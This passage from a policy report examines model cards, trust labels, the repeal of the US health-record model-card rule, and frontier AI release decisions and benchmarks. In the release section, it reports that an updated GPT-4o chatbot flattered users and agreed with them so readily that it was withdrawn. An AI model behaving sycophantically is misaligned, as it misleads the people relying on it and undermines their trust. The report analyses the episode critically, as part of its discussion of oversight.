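Developers usually described how they had trained a model, which helps other developers adapt it, but seldom described where it fails. When they reported test results, they tended to give one score for the whole test set, although Mitchell and colleagues had made results for separate groups the central part of the card. Software automatically generated about 85% of the sections on environmental impact.

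Two teams who read smaller samples by hand found similar gaps. *The State of Documentation Practices of Third-party Machine Learning Models and Datasets* (Lang Oreamuno, Khan and colleagues, 2023) reports that only one of 378 Hugging Face cards from July 2022 (0.3%) had a section on ethical considerations.

Bhat, Coursey and colleagues (2023), in *Aspirations and Practice of ML Model Documentation*, searched GitHub, a site where programmers share code, and found only 24 projects with recognisable model cards. They also checked 132 model descriptions from GitHub, Hugging Face and companies. About a third named uses to avoid, and fewer than a tenth explained how the developers had dealt with ethical problems. The Hugging Face cards contained about as much information as GitHub descriptions that were not labelled as model cards, so the label alone seems to have done little to improve documentation.

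Cards have become more common since then. *Anatomy of a Machine Learning Ecosystem* (2025) reports that 67% of the models on Hugging Face had one, with a median length of 238 words. *Automatic Model Card Generation Using an LLM* (2026) found cards for 993 of the site's top 1,000 models. The contents may have improved too, at least for popular models. *Learning From the Best* (2026) used a keyword search and found sections on intended use, limitations, risks or misuse in 12 of 18 popular cards, but that sample is tiny, and a keyword search cannot measure a section's quality.

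### Adding cards to 42 models

Liang and colleagues also tested whether a better card changes how often a model is downloaded. They chose 42 popular models that had no card or one of at most 100 words. A member of the team who worked for Hugging Face wrote new cards averaging about 600 words, which took around 40 minutes each. The team posted 26 of them in one week of November 2022 and the other 16 the following week. They compared average weekly downloads in the three weeks before and after, and did the same for 92 similar models that got no new card.

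The comparison models were necessary because downloads can rise or fall for reasons that have nothing to do with cards. The researchers used a method called difference-in-differences, which subtracts any change that both groups share:

effect of the cards = change for models with new cards − change for comparison models

In the first batch, downloads rose by 2.2% for the models with new cards and 2.4% for the comparison models, so the cards had no visible effect. In the second batch, downloads rose by 29% for the models with new cards, while the comparison models showed no significant change. The 29% estimate is imprecise, with a 95% confidence interval from 10.6% to 47.5%.

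The researchers suggest that Thanksgiving may have hidden an effect in the first batch. This explanation is weak, because the holiday fell on 24 November that year, within three weeks of both batches. The small number of models is a more likely reason for the difference. Each model counted equally, so if one model's downloads had tripled, the average for the second batch would have risen by 12.5 percentage points. The experiment is some evidence that good cards can attract users, but it would need to be repeated with many more models.

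Even a reliable increase in downloads would not show that people chose better. A programmer who wants to summarise long contracts might learn from a card that the model ignores everything beyond a certain length, and pick another model. The card would then have helped the programmer choose while reducing the first model's downloads. A card can also attract downloads simply because it includes code to copy. To measure better choices, researchers would have to know what each person needed a model for and whether the one they picked was suitable.

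The experiment also did not make anyone accountable. A Hugging Face employee wrote the cards, so the models' developers did not have to explain anything. The new cards gave nobody the power to make a developer fix a serious flaw that a user found.

### How analysts use cards

For *Interactive Model Cards* (2022), Crisan, Drouhard and colleagues recruited 20 analysts from fields such as finance and marketing who used machine learning at work but had no formal training in it. Each analyst thought aloud while reading the Hugging Face card for a model that labels sentences as positive or negative.

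Almost half of the non-experts could not say correctly what the model did. Four thought it sorted text in a more general way, and another mistook a dataset for the model. Ten experts the researchers interviewed earlier had expected non-experts to struggle, but the researchers were still surprised by how many did.

The analysts then tried an interactive card that let them type in their own sentences and see how accurate the model was for different groups of people. Eighteen of the 20 found it easier to read and understand than the ordinary card. It probably helped that they had all just read the ordinary card and watched a demonstration of the interactive one. Some of the features they liked, such as a plain summary at the top and warnings about small samples, would also work in an ordinary card.

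Most analysts saw the card as something to share. Eighteen described how they would use the interactive version to explain a model to colleagues or clients, and one thought it would help get approval for new software. Another would keep six or seven cards open at once to rule out unsuitable models. The analysts would not read for long, though, and one expected to lose patience after 30 or 40 seconds.

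The sections on ethics had the least effect. Only four analysts thought the examples about sensitive groups could start a discussion, and one asked how anyone could know which uses were "unintended". Another took "bias" to mean a technical fault in how a model fits its data, not discrimination. Mitchell and colleagues designed the card partly to prevent unsuitable uses, and that purpose depends most on these sections.

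Crisan and colleagues learned how analysts expected to use a card but did not track what they did later. Two more recent studies also did not follow readers to see which model they chose. *Human-aligned AI Model Cards with Weighted Hierarchy Architecture* (2025) tested a new format on 23 practitioners and describes the findings as preliminary. In *Evaluation Cards*, Reuel, Chim and colleagues (2026) interviewed 12 evaluators, engineers and policy specialists about which details they need when they read test results. The team also collected about 100,000 published results and found that 96.5% lacked at least one basic setting needed to repeat the test, so even a careful expert could not have checked those results from the published information.

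### Labels for the public

People assessed by an AI system are even less likely than analysts to read its model card. A certification label is simpler, because it only tells them that a product has passed an audit. *Certification Labels for Trustworthy AI* (Scharowski, Benk and colleagues, 2023) tested such a label in a survey of 302 people in Switzerland, a sample that matched the population by age and gender.

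Each person chose one high-stakes use of AI (medical diagnosis, hiring or loan approval) and one low-stakes use (music recommendations, route planning or price comparison). They rated from 0 to 100 how much they would trust the AI and how willing they would be to use it. The researchers then introduced the Digital Trust Label, a real Swiss label with 35 criteria covering security, data protection, reliability and fair treatment of users. People rated the same two systems again, knowing that each had earned the label.

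With the label, average trust rose from 49 to 58 for high-stakes uses and from 67 to 73 for low-stakes uses. Willingness to use the AI rose from 53 to 61 for high-stakes uses and from 72 to 76 for low-stakes uses. Some of the increase may come from the study's design. Everyone rated the systems first without the label and then with it, right after reading about it, so they could easily guess what the researchers expected. The study had no second group that rated the systems twice without seeing a label, which would have shown how much ratings rise without one.

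The team also interviewed 12 people about the label. Eleven understood the security criteria as the label's designers intended, but only two understood "fair user interaction", which includes equal treatment, as intended. This is discouraging for bias audits, since their subject is fairness. Some interviewees noticed that the label did not cover accuracy and worried that it could lead to "blind trust".

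Later experiments found smaller effects or none. *In seal we trust?* (Wischnewski, Krämer and colleagues, 2024) found that seals generally did not change people's trust in AI systems, except among those who trusted the institution that issued the seal. People may therefore transfer their opinion of the issuer to the product. Interviewees in the Swiss study wanted auditors with no financial ties to the companies they certify. Interviewees in *Bridging the Communication Gap* (Fischer, Wischnewski and colleagues, 2025) were divided over whether companies should certify themselves.

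In *Formal verification for robo-advisors*, Tausch, Wischnewski and colleagues (2025) asked 520 people to imagine investing inherited money through an online bank. One group had an automated adviser with no quality information, and a second had one certified by an agency. A third had a formally verified adviser, meaning that a mathematical proof guaranteed it would take their preferences into account. A fourth had a certified human adviser. These differences had almost no effect on trust.

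One possible explanation, which researchers call the trust tipping point, is that a label cannot raise people's trust much further if they already trust a product enough. This is consistent with the Swiss study, where trust increased more for high-stakes uses, which people had trusted less to begin with. But it does not explain why a proof made so little difference to people deciding about their own inheritance. Many of them probably did not know how much assurance a formal proof gives. People in the 2024 study wanted verification seals most, even though they understood them least.

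### Whether trust follows quality

Higher trust is an improvement only if the system is trustworthy. A useful label would also make people trust poor systems less, but Scharowski and colleagues showed people only a system that had passed its audit, so the study didn't test how they would respond to a poor one.

Pfeuffer (2026), in *The Impact of AI Trustworthiness Labels on the Perception of AI Products*, tested a label that could rate a product poorly. A hundred people in Germany and Austria rated invented smart fridges and voice assistants. Some products had no label, and others had a traffic-light label showing low, medium or high trustworthiness. Trust rose with each level, as did people's intention to use the product and the price they would pay. Advertising slogans made no difference to trust. Pfeuffer assigned the colours at random, so the experiment shows that people respond to a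 label whether or not it is accurate.

People rated products without a label about the same as those with a medium one. If labels are voluntary, a company that expects a red-light rating is better off without a label. The Digital Trust Label, for example, is voluntary, and a company that falls short must fix the problems before it can display the label. New York employers have a similar incentive to keep a poor audit private.

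*Disparate Impact Diminishes Consumer Trust Even for Advantaged Users* (2021) comes closest to testing how people react to a failed bias audit. It concerned an app that was meant to persuade people to make better financial decisions but treated men and women unequally. The unequal treatment lowered people's trust in the app and their willingness to use it, and those it favoured lost as much trust as those it disadvantaged. A poor impact ratio might therefore matter even to people who would gain from the disparity, provided they understood the ratio. The label experiments do not show whether people would understand it, because the labels contained no impact ratios or error rates.

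People's stated trust can also differ from their behavior. In *Warning labels shift perceptions of sycophantic AI, but not its influence* (2026), people discussed a real personal dilemma with a chatbot that tended to agree with them. Explicit warnings about this tendency lowered their stated trust by 0.11 to 0.18 standard deviations, which would be about two to four points on a 100-point scale if the standard deviation were 20 points. The warnings had little effect on how much the chatbot's advice influenced them.

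Experience seems to affect trust more than labels do. Participants in the investment experiment rated their advisers, and the researchers then told them that the investment had succeeded or failed. This news changed their trust substantially. But one result is poor evidence of an adviser's quality, since a sound adviser can lose money in a bad year.

According to OwnYourAI, an AI vendor, an unreliable system loses more trust if it is certified, because certification raises people's expectations. If that is right, users will eventually stop trusting a system with a misleading certificate, but only if they can see its mistakes, and applicants usually can't see when a hiring tool has wrongly rejected them.

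### Experts who read on the public's behalf

A document can still protect people who never read it. Scharowski and colleagues argue that the public lacks the access and expertise to judge technical documentation, and so depends on auditors and regulators to judge it. For example, a company's compliance officer might read a bias audit and refuse to buy the tool, and applicants would benefit without knowing the audit existed.

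Experts seem to get more out of such documents than the public does. *Impact Assessment Card* (2025) compared a card that briefly summarizes an AI system's risks and benefits with a longer report, testing 65 developers, 65 compliance experts and 105 members of the public. All three groups worked faster and better with the card. One task was to write an email, and the emails written with the card had average ratings of 3.59 for compliance experts, 3.53 for developers and 2.92 for the public. The public's lower rating may partly reflect less practice at writing professional emails.

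Expertise is not enough if the reader is careless or has no reason to object. New York's enforcement agency found far fewer problems in companies' audits than the state's auditors found in the same audits, and Paramount posted an audit of Pymetrics with an apparent mistake. Researchers could test the argument for expert readers more directly by giving purchasing staff good and bad audits of similar products and recording which they buy.

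## The US rule requiring model cards in health-record software, and its repeal

Many American hospitals have purchasing staff, safety officers and committees who could read technical documents on patients' behalf. Since January 2025, a federal rule has required makers of health-record software to give hospitals a document much like a model card for each predictive tool they supply. In October 2026, the agency that issued the rule repealed that requirement, partly because clinicians seldom opened the cards. The repeal takes effect on 28 December 2026.

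### What developers had to disclose

The Office of the National Coordinator for Health Information Technology (ONC), part of the US Department of Health and Human Services, runs a voluntary certification programme for the software hospitals use to keep patients' records. Hospitals rely on certified software to take part in some Medicare programmes, and more than 96% of them use it, according to the law firm Mintz's *HHS, ONC HTI-1 Final Rule Introduces New Transparency Requirements for Artificial Intelligence* (2024). ONC added requirements for AI in a rule called HTI-1, and developers had to comply with them from 31 December 2024 (JD Supra, *Understanding ONC’s Health AI Transparency and Risk Management Regulatory Framework*).

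HTI-1 covers "predictive decision support interventions", which are tools that learn relationships from training data and then produce a prediction, classification, recommendation, evaluation or analysis. Alabama HIMSS's *Healthcare Reform* lists alerts, patient lists, dashboards and reminder messages among the forms they can take. The definition includes a sepsis alert trained on past patients' records, but not a drug-interaction warning that a programmer copied from a pharmacy textbook.

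For each predictive tool, the software had to offer plain-language descriptions of 31 "source attributes". The regulation sorts them into nine groups.

| Group | Attributes | What they cover |
|---|---|---|
| Details and output | 4 | Who developed the tool, who paid for it, what it calculates |
| Purpose | 4 | Intended use, patients and users, and its role in the decision |
| Uses to avoid | 2 | Unsuitable tasks and settings, known risks and limits |
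| Development and inputs | 4 | Whose data trained it, whether it uses race, sex or age |
| Fairness in development | 2 | How the developer tried to reduce bias |
| External validation | 4 | Who tested it on data from elsewhere, and how |
| Performance | 5 | Accuracy and fairness in the developer's data and in outside data |
| Monitoring | 4 | How often someone rechecks it, and results on local data |
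| Updates | 2 | How often the developer revises and corrects it |

Like New York City's law on hiring tools, HTI-1 set no minimum score. It also did not require developers to commission an external validation. If there was none, the software had to indicate that the information was unavailable, which a careful buyer might find informative.

The rule opened the attributes inside health-record software to only some of a hospital's users. The *HTI-1 Final Rule Fact Sheet* (2024), from the health IT association HIMSS, refers to a "limited end-user pool" who could also write and revise the entries. The law firm Covington's *HHS Proposes Changes to the Health IT Certification Program* (2026) explains that developers had to fill in the attributes only for tools they supplied as part of certified software. If a hospital built its own tool or bought one from another company, the software had to provide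 the fields, but somebody else had to complete them, so users needed to be able to edit the entries.

Developers also had a duty to manage risk, whether or not anyone read the attributes. Bipartisan Policy Center's *First Into the Breach* explains that they had to evaluate and reduce risks to accuracy, fairness and safety, describe how they acquired and managed data, and submit a summary for a public website. A developer that neglected either duty could lose its certification, so ONC was, at least formally, a forum in Bovens's sense.

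### The Epic sepsis model

Sepsis is a life-threatening reaction to infection, and patients do better if doctors treat it early. Epic, the largest American supplier of hospital record software, offered a model that scored patients' risk of sepsis, and hundreds of hospitals used it. Epic had developed the model on about 405,000 hospital encounters at three health systems and reported an area under the curve of 0.76 to 0.83. This measure is the probability that the model gives a higher score to a randomly chosen patient who develops sepsis than to one who does not. Random guessing would score 0.5.

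In *External Validation of a Widely Implemented Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model in Hospitalized Patients* (2021), Andrew Wong and colleagues tested the model on 38,455 hospital stays at the University of Michigan and measured an area under the curve of 0.63. Patients developed sepsis in 2,552 of the stays. At a score that would trigger an alert, the model flagged 6,971 stays, but only 843 of those involved sepsis. It missed two-thirds of the cases and raised about seven false alarms for every correct one. It also added little to what doctors already noticed, since it flagged only 183 patients with sepsis who had not received antibiotics in time.

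Epic objected that the researchers had not tuned the model first, as a hospital should before using it. That is a fair point about Michigan's figures, but it also means that a hospital could not learn from Epic's own figures how well the model would work there. Epic overhauled the model in 2022. The improvement came after bad publicity and before any disclosure rule, much as it did for the face analysis companies.

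A hospital considering the sepsis model would have seen from the 31 attributes where the training data came from, and either the results of an external validation or a statement that none were available. It could still have been misled, because an accurate card would have reported 0.76 to 0.83 as the result on the developer's data, and a hurried reader might have looked no further. Even a good external validation describes other hospitals' patients, so the card would have been useful mainly for showing the hospital what it still had to test.

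A card can also expose a poor choice of what to predict. In a letter opposing the repeal, the California Department of Justice (2026) cites a 2019 study of a tool that selected patients for extra care. The tool used the cost of patients' care to estimate how ill they were. Because Black patients had less access to care, less was spent on them, and the tool underestimated their needs. An accuracy score for predicted cost would not have revealed this problem, but a card stating that the tool predicted cost might have, if the reader had asked whether cost was the right thing to predict.

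### How many hospitals test the tools themselves

In *Current Use and Evaluation of Artificial Intelligence and Predictive Models in US Hospitals*, Paige Nong and colleagues (2025) analysed a national survey of 2,425 hospitals. In 2023, 65% of the hospitals used predictive models, and 79% of those got models from their health-record developer. Of the hospitals that used models, 61% had checked a model's accuracy on their own patients' data and 44% had checked it for bias. Hospitals with high operating margins, and those that built their own models, were more likely to check.

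ONC's own analysis of the 2024 survey gave higher figures, about four in five for accuracy and three in four for bias. Hospitals assessed themselves in both years, and a "yes" can mean anything from a full validation to a brief look at one tool. Both surveys came before developers had to supply the attributes, so they cannot show whether the cards led to more or better checks. They do show that hospitals without the money or statisticians to test a model stand to lose most from the repeal, because they have little except the developer's information to go on.

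California's inquiry found the same dependence on vendors. In August 2022 the state's attorney general began asking hospitals how they dealt with racial and ethnic disparities in commercial decision tools. Many relied on the vendor's assurance that a tool was ethical and unbiased, and knew little about how it worked because the vendor treated that information as proprietary. Some had removed race from the data but did not report testing whether this reduced bias. The inquiry began more than two years before the cards became compulsory, so these answers are good evidence that hospitals needed information, but not that the cards met that need.

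### The proposal to remove the cards

ONC published its proposal, HTI-5, on 29 December 2025 and took comments for 60 days, according to ONC's *Health Data, Technology, and Interoperability* (2025). ONC proposed removing 34 of the programme's 60 certification criteria and revising seven, including the one on decision support. The ACR, which represents radiologists, noted that ONC proposed to drop the model cards partly to comply with a presidential order on removing barriers to AI.

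California's letter quotes four more of ONC's reasons and answers each. The first was that most clinical users lacked the time or training to use the attributes. ONC added that no public evidence showed that "a single doctor, nurse, or administrator" had opened, recorded or changed an attribute. The second was that the expected benefits had not appeared, since no published research showed that the cards had improved how hospitals evaluated or used AI. But the requirement had been in force for less than a year, and researchers would have needed most of that time just to collect data.

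ONC's third reason was that developers of certified software thought it "unacceptable" that other technology companies selling similar tools did not have to meet the same requirement. The complaint has some force, because HTI-1 required disclosures from Epic but not from a start-up that sold a sepsis alert directly to a hospital. California replied that ONC should not lower its standard to match the least regulated seller, particularly because certification makes buyers more likely to trust and adopt a product.

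The fourth reason was that less paperwork would encourage innovation. California argued that ONC had counted the burden on developers but not on hospitals. A federal rule against discrimination in health care requires hospitals to make reasonable efforts to identify decision tools that use characteristics such as race, sex or age. Hospitals would still have this duty after losing a standard source of the information they need to meet it.

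Other groups representing hospitals and doctors also opposed the removal. They welcomed less regulation in general, as Healthcare Dive reported, but argued that dropping the cards would weaken trust in clinical AI. The American Hospital Association had supported "reasonable algorithmic transparency" when ONC issued HTI-1, calling it a critical first step (AHA, 2023). In June 2026, while ONC was considering the comments, HHS's own leaders said the health sector wanted help evaluating AI tools (Olsen, 2026, *HHS details takeaways from sweeping AI request for information*).

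### The final rule

ONC released the final rule on 26 October 2026. It removed 14 criteria instead of the 34 it had proposed to remove, but it did not scale back the proposed AI repeal. Pennic (2026) reports in *ONC Finalizes HTI-5 Deregulatory Rule to Cut $1.55B in Health IT Compliance* that the rule removes the source attributes, the risk management duty and the requirement to keep both up to date. GAO, Congress's audit office, confirms the effective date of 28 December in its review, *Department of Health and Human Services*.

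A large majority of those who commented on the cards had opposed removing them, according to Nonalgorithmic's blog post *Who is exposed when the label comes off?* (2026). The post summarises ONC's reasons for removing them as low use by clinicians during care, a compliance burden that discouraged investment, and the role of other regulators. ONC acknowledged the value of transparency but left the safety of algorithms to the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) and the rule against discrimination.

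The appeal to other regulators is the weakest of these reasons. The FDA reviews software that counts as a medical device, but many of the decision tools in health records do not. Nonalgorithmic points out that only the discrimination rule remains for those tools. A sepsis model that misses two-thirds of cases in every racial group is a bad model, but it may not discriminate against anyone. The Regulatory Review's *The Governance Gap in Clinical AI* (2026) reports warnings that HTI-5 would end the only federal transparency requirement for AI inside certified health records.

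The argument from cost is hard to assess. The department estimates savings of $1.55 billion, which is the present value of all future savings from the whole rule and is equivalent to about $108 million a year. The estimate covers 14 abolished criteria and other changes as well as the cards, so it does not show what the cards cost or whether they were worth it. The rule itself, ONC's *Health Data, Technology, and Interoperability* (2026), also predicts that lower barriers to certification will bring in more competitors and give hospitals more choice, but more choice helps a hospital less if it cannot compare the products.

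The EHR Association (2026), which represents the software's developers, was pleased that ONC had adopted several of its recommendations. Its statement did not mention model cards.

### Who reads a model card

If the cards were meant for doctors and nurses, low use is a serious objection. A nurse who gets a sepsis alert has to decide whether to examine the patient, and will not stop to read how the developer validated the model. The studies of readers described earlier give little reason to expect otherwise.

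The Regulatory Review argues that ONC misunderstood the purpose of the attributes, which was to give purchasing officers, compliance staff and quality committees a standard set of facts for comparing vendors and auditing the tools already in use. HTI-1's design supports this reading, because it gave access to a limited group of users. But Pennic describes the attributes as information for clinicians at the point of care, and if developers built the displays for clinicians, they may have shown the cards to the wrong people.

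A usage rate for model cards can mean different things depending on who is expected to read them. Suppose a hospital has 2,000 clinicians who never open the cards and a committee of eight who read the card for every new AI tool before deciding whether to approve it. Only 0.4% of the potential readers use the cards, but the hospital adopts no tool without someone reading its card.

ONC's statement in the proposal did include administrators, but it concerned public evidence, and there was none in either direction. ONC could have found out by asking developers how often people in each job opened the attributes. It already had a way to collect such figures, because HTI-1 also required developers to report certain measures of how customers use their software, but none of those measures concerned source attributes. HIMSS notes that certified software also had to export feedback on decision support,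 including the user, the date and the action taken. This feedback records what people thought of an alert, not whether anyone read about the model behind it.

The committees' records could show how many tools they rejected, restricted or sent back for testing because of something in a card. That would be better evidence than even a complete count of readers, which would not settle the dispute because a committee can open a card and approve the tool anyway. Researchers could also compare the cards from early 2025 with those from late 2026. If more of the later cards reported an external validation, developers may have tested more because they had to disclose the result, which would be a benefit even if few people read the cards. Nobody seems to have published either kind of study.

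The defenders have some evidence that institutions wanted the cards. California cites the Coalition for Health AI, an association of health systems and technology companies, which collected more than 150 responses from members in March 2025. About 90% rated transparency as important, but the coalition promotes model cards, and people readily call transparency important without acting on it. The coalition also introduced its own cards at 36 health systems, which is better evidence because it took some effort. *ONC HTI-1*, part of a governance guide for academic medical centres, requires the source attributes on its checklist for new clinical tools and reports that several major centres adopted the model card format because of the rule. This suggests that some committees used the attributes, though probably at the hospitals best able to manage without them.

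Neither side has shown whether the cards changed which tools hospitals used. ONC treated the missing evidence as a reason to repeal the requirement. It could have kept the cards for another year or two and required developers to report who opened them, which would have cost little compared with building the displays.

### What hospitals can demand by contract

The repeal does not forbid model cards. Nonalgorithmic advises hospitals to write the 31 attributes into their purchase agreements and require a new set with every update of a model. A contract can also go further than HTI-1 did. A hospital could require a trial on its own patients' data, set a minimum accuracy, and reserve the right to switch the tool off and stop paying if the model falls below it. These terms would let the hospital hold the vendor to account by imposing a consequence, a power the federal rule never gave it.

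How much information a hospital gets will depend on its bargaining power. A large university system can probably insist on an external validation. A small rural hospital usually takes the standard contract, and the developer has little reason to fear losing its business because replacing its record system would be slow and very expensive. Under HTI-1, both hospitals received the same 31 answers without having to ask. Hospitals could recover part of this benefit by buying jointly or agreeing on one form, such as the Coalition for Health AI's card, so that developers don't have to answer a different questionnaire for each customer.

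Contracts also make it riskier for a developer to exaggerate. In 2024 the Texas attorney general reached a settlement with a health AI company over allegedly false claims about its products. Such cases are still possible after the repeal, but only if the developer has made a claim. If a hospital neither asks for nor receives an accuracy figure, it and the state have no false statement to challenge.

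Monitoring is harder to replace, because HTI-1 made developers manage risks for as long as they supplied a tool. From 28 December, a hospital that wants this monitoring must pay the developer for it or do it itself. Nonalgorithmic recommends that hospitals log which alerts staff override, which outputs they reverse and how long each review takes. It cites Medicare's pilot of AI in prior authorisation, where such records showed how often human reviewers changed the outcome. A log of overrides would have revealed the sepsis model's false alarms fairly quickly, but not the 1,709 cases in which the model raised no alert, so the hospital would also have to check the records of patients who developed sepsis without one.

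## Benchmarks and system cards in the release of frontier models

Once the federal rule lapses, hospitals will have to bargain for information about the AI tools they buy. Customers of frontier developers have long depended on what those companies choose to test and publish, although California and the European Union now require some documents. Several developers have published rules that link test results to release decisions. Some releases followed those rules closely, but in others the model came out before its safety report, or without one.

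### From a test result to a release decision

A safety framework is a developer's published policy on severe risks. It names capability thresholds, which are abilities that would call for more protection if a model gained them, such as being able to help someone with basic scientific training make a biological weapon. Staff test each new model to estimate whether it has reached a threshold. If it has, or if they cannot tell, the company is supposed to add safeguards or delay the release until it can add them.

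Some thresholds are too complicated for any single test to settle. One in Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) concerns AI that speeds up AI research. Anthropic will consider it met if its models could replace all the company's research scientists and engineers at no more than five times the cost, or if automated research plausibly doubles the pace of AI progress. Doubling the pace means making two years' progress, at the earlier rate, in one. If developers would normally use three times as much computing power each year, and use it three times as efficiently, the combined yearly gain would be ninefold (3 × 3). At double the pace, it would be 81-fold (9 × 9). No benchmark measures this gain, so staff have to estimate how fast progress would have been without AI's help, and then how much of the difference is due to AI.

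Anthropic's earlier policy committed it to safeguards that would keep the risk from its own models acceptably low, whatever its competitors did. In February 2026 the company rewrote the policy to separate its own plans from its recommendations for the whole industry, which it does not promise to follow alone. It argues that if careful developers stopped while others continued, the least careful would set the pace. That may be true, but the change weakens the link between a test result and a consequence. Zvi Mowshowitz objected in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3* that "the central principle is trust", since the company can rewrite the policy whenever it likes.

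### Who decides, and who can overrule them

At Anthropic, the chief executive and an employee called the Responsible Scaling Officer decide whether a risk assessment is adequate and whether to go ahead. They then inform the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a body that elects most of the board. The board and the trust must approve the assessment only if the case for going ahead relies heavily on the argument that other companies' models pose similar risks. GovAI's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0* notes that the company can therefore report that the industry's risks are unacceptably high and still proceed. The trust can also demand an outside review.

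OpenAI has a similar arrangement. Under the April 2025 version of its *Preparedness Framework*, an internal safety group advises, the company's leaders decide, and the board can reverse their decision. At each company, the people who could overrule a release are that company's own directors or trustees.

The companies also judge their own compliance. After the first year of its policy, Anthropic reported that it had finished one round of tests three days late and that some tests had lacked basic techniques for getting the best performance from a model. It considered the risk minimal and lengthened the interval between tests from three months to six. The current policy adds a yearly outside review, which checks whether Anthropic followed its procedures but not whether its decisions were sound.

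The people who write safety reports work for the executives who make the release decisions. David Robinson, who led the writing of OpenAI's reports, had resigned by early October 2026 and called the company's culture "broken", according to Digital Market Reports' *OpenAI Safety Report Leader Resigns* (2026). OpenAI replied that it was strengthening its controls and that it slowed down when necessary. Robinson was well placed to see how much the reports mattered inside the company, though his resignation does not show that any of them was false. Outsiders cannot weigh OpenAI's reply without knowing which releases it slowed and why.

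### Release decisions in 2025 and 2026

| Date | Model | Evidence or document | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| March 2025 | Gemini 2.5 Pro | Model card about three weeks after release | Google released it as "experimental" |
| April 2025 | GPT-4.1 | No system card | OpenAI released it, saying it was not a frontier model |
| April 2025 | GPT-4o update | Good test results, but some testers had doubts | OpenAI released it and withdrew it within days |
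| May 2025 | Claude Opus 4 | Tests could not rule out the weapons threshold | Anthropic released it with stronger safeguards |
| February 2026 | Claude Opus 4.6 | Anthropic judged it to be below the AI research threshold | Anthropic released it and published a report on sabotage risk |
| November 2026 | Claude Mythos 5.2 | Anthropic judged it to be below the revised threshold, with some uncertainty | Anthropic released it |
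| November 2026 | Anthropic's next model | Security and alignment below the standard Anthropic wanted | Anthropic delayed training by at least six weeks |

Claude Opus 4 is the clearest case of a test affecting a release. Anthropic asked people to plan how to acquire a biological weapon. According to the model's system card, those with only the internet scored 25% on average, while those who also had the model scored 63%. Anthropic could no longer rule out that the model had crossed the threshold, though it did not conclude that it had. It therefore released the model with added filters that block dangerous answers and tighter security against theft.

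Eight days earlier, Anthropic had also narrowed the security standard by amending a footnote to exclude theft by sophisticated insiders. It described the revision as minor. The narrower standard may have been reasonable, but Anthropic was changing a requirement that it had to meet itself.

The releases of Gemini 2.5 Pro and GPT-4.1 show how easily a developer can postpone or avoid a report. Google said it had tested Gemini 2.5 Pro, but it published no model card for the first three weeks after release. Each company decided for itself whether it had to publish a report, Google by calling its model "experimental" and OpenAI by calling GPT-4.1 "not a frontier model". New York employers have similar freedom to decide whether the city's hiring law covers their software.

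Good results can also mislead the developer. Before OpenAI updated GPT-4o, the new version did well in standard tests and users in a small trial liked it, but some expert testers felt its behaviour was slightly off. OpenAI released it anyway. The chatbot flattered users and agreed with them so readily that the company withdrew the update. In *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), OpenAI admitted that it had not tested for this behaviour before release.

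By 2026 Anthropic was finding it hard to apply its threshold for AI research. It determined that Opus 4.6 had not crossed the version then in force, but conceded that the judgement was more subjective than it would like. The problem recurred with Mythos 5.2 under the revised threshold. *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (Zinner, 2026) compares two documents that Anthropic produced a day apart. The system card, dated 9 November, gives the company's view that Mythos 5.2 had not met the threshold, "though this assessment is uncertain". On 10 November Anthropic told investors in a securities filing that it had met the threshold, because of what it expected from future models and its overall rate of progress.

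Zinner notes that the card and the filing can both be true, since the card is about one model and the filing is about the direction of the company's research. But a customer who read only the card would have missed the filing's more important finding.

Five days before the filing, METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, questioned Anthropic's position in a review of the company's August risk report. (Anthropic publishes such reports every three to six months, separately from system cards.) METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agrees that the catastrophic risk from the company's July models was low, but finds it plausible that they had already crossed the early-warning threshold. Anthropic had warned investors that it might soon meet the threshold, so the review may not have caused the change.

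METR saw a great deal of private data that its readers cannot see. According to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), Anthropic removed most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, on the ground that it could help competitors. METR was free to disclose the removal and to publish its main conclusions. The public therefore has a second opinion of some value, but has to take much of it on trust.

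The training delay is the most costly decision in the table. On 30 November, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, announced that the company had postponed pretraining, the first and largest stage of building a model, from November to January. In a passage quoted in *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026), he gives two main reasons, better security for the model's weights and better alignment, and denies that any incident prompted the delay. Anthropic also paused the general release of new advanced models, according to *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety* (Eadicicco, 2026).

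Amodei justified the delay by citing a higher standard rather than a failed test. Outsiders will find it hard to tell when Anthropic has met that standard, although evaluators with employee-like access might be able to. Amodei (2026) confirms in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* that such evaluators have begun work at the company. A six-week delay is long for a company whose rivals are often only a few months behind, but its effect on the world may be small. The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, estimated that it would postpone dangerous capabilities by a median of two to three days. Lifland (2026), writing for the group in *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*, welcomes Amodei's essay but argues that making the risks very small would take many years of slower development.

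### What a benchmark score can show

Developers keep many of their tests for dangerous capabilities private, but the scores they advertise at release come mostly from public benchmarks, which vary in quality. In *Measuring What Matters* (2025), Bean and colleagues had 29 experts review 445 benchmarks from leading AI conferences for validity, meaning whether a test measures the ability it is meant to measure. Many benchmarks defined that ability vaguely or in a way other researchers would dispute, and only 16% used statistical tests to compare models.

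SWE-bench Verified, for years the standard benchmark for programming, illustrates the usual problems. It contains 500 tasks from public software projects. In each, a model reads a description of a fault and changes the code, and automatic tests check whether the change works. Early on, when models failed most tasks, a large rise in the score was good evidence that they had got better at this kind of repair.

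By early 2026 the leading models scored about 80%, and OpenAI announced that it would stop reporting scores on the benchmark. Its staff had examined 138 tasks that models often failed and found that at least 59% of them (about 82) had flawed automatic tests that could reject correct solutions. If all 82 did, even a perfect programmer would pass only 418 of the 500 tasks, or about 84%. The benchmark was therefore nearly saturated, meaning that the best models were so close to the highest achievable score that it could hardly distinguish between them.

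OpenAI also found signs of contamination, which occurs when a model has seen the test material during training. The projects and their repairs were on the internet, and leading models could reproduce some of the original repairs from memory. Suppose a model can solve 60% of unfamiliar tasks but has memorised the answers to 100 of the 500. It solves those 100 and 60% of the other 400, for a total of 340, or 68%. A model that solves 65% of unfamiliar tasks and has memorised none would rank below it, despite being better at programming.

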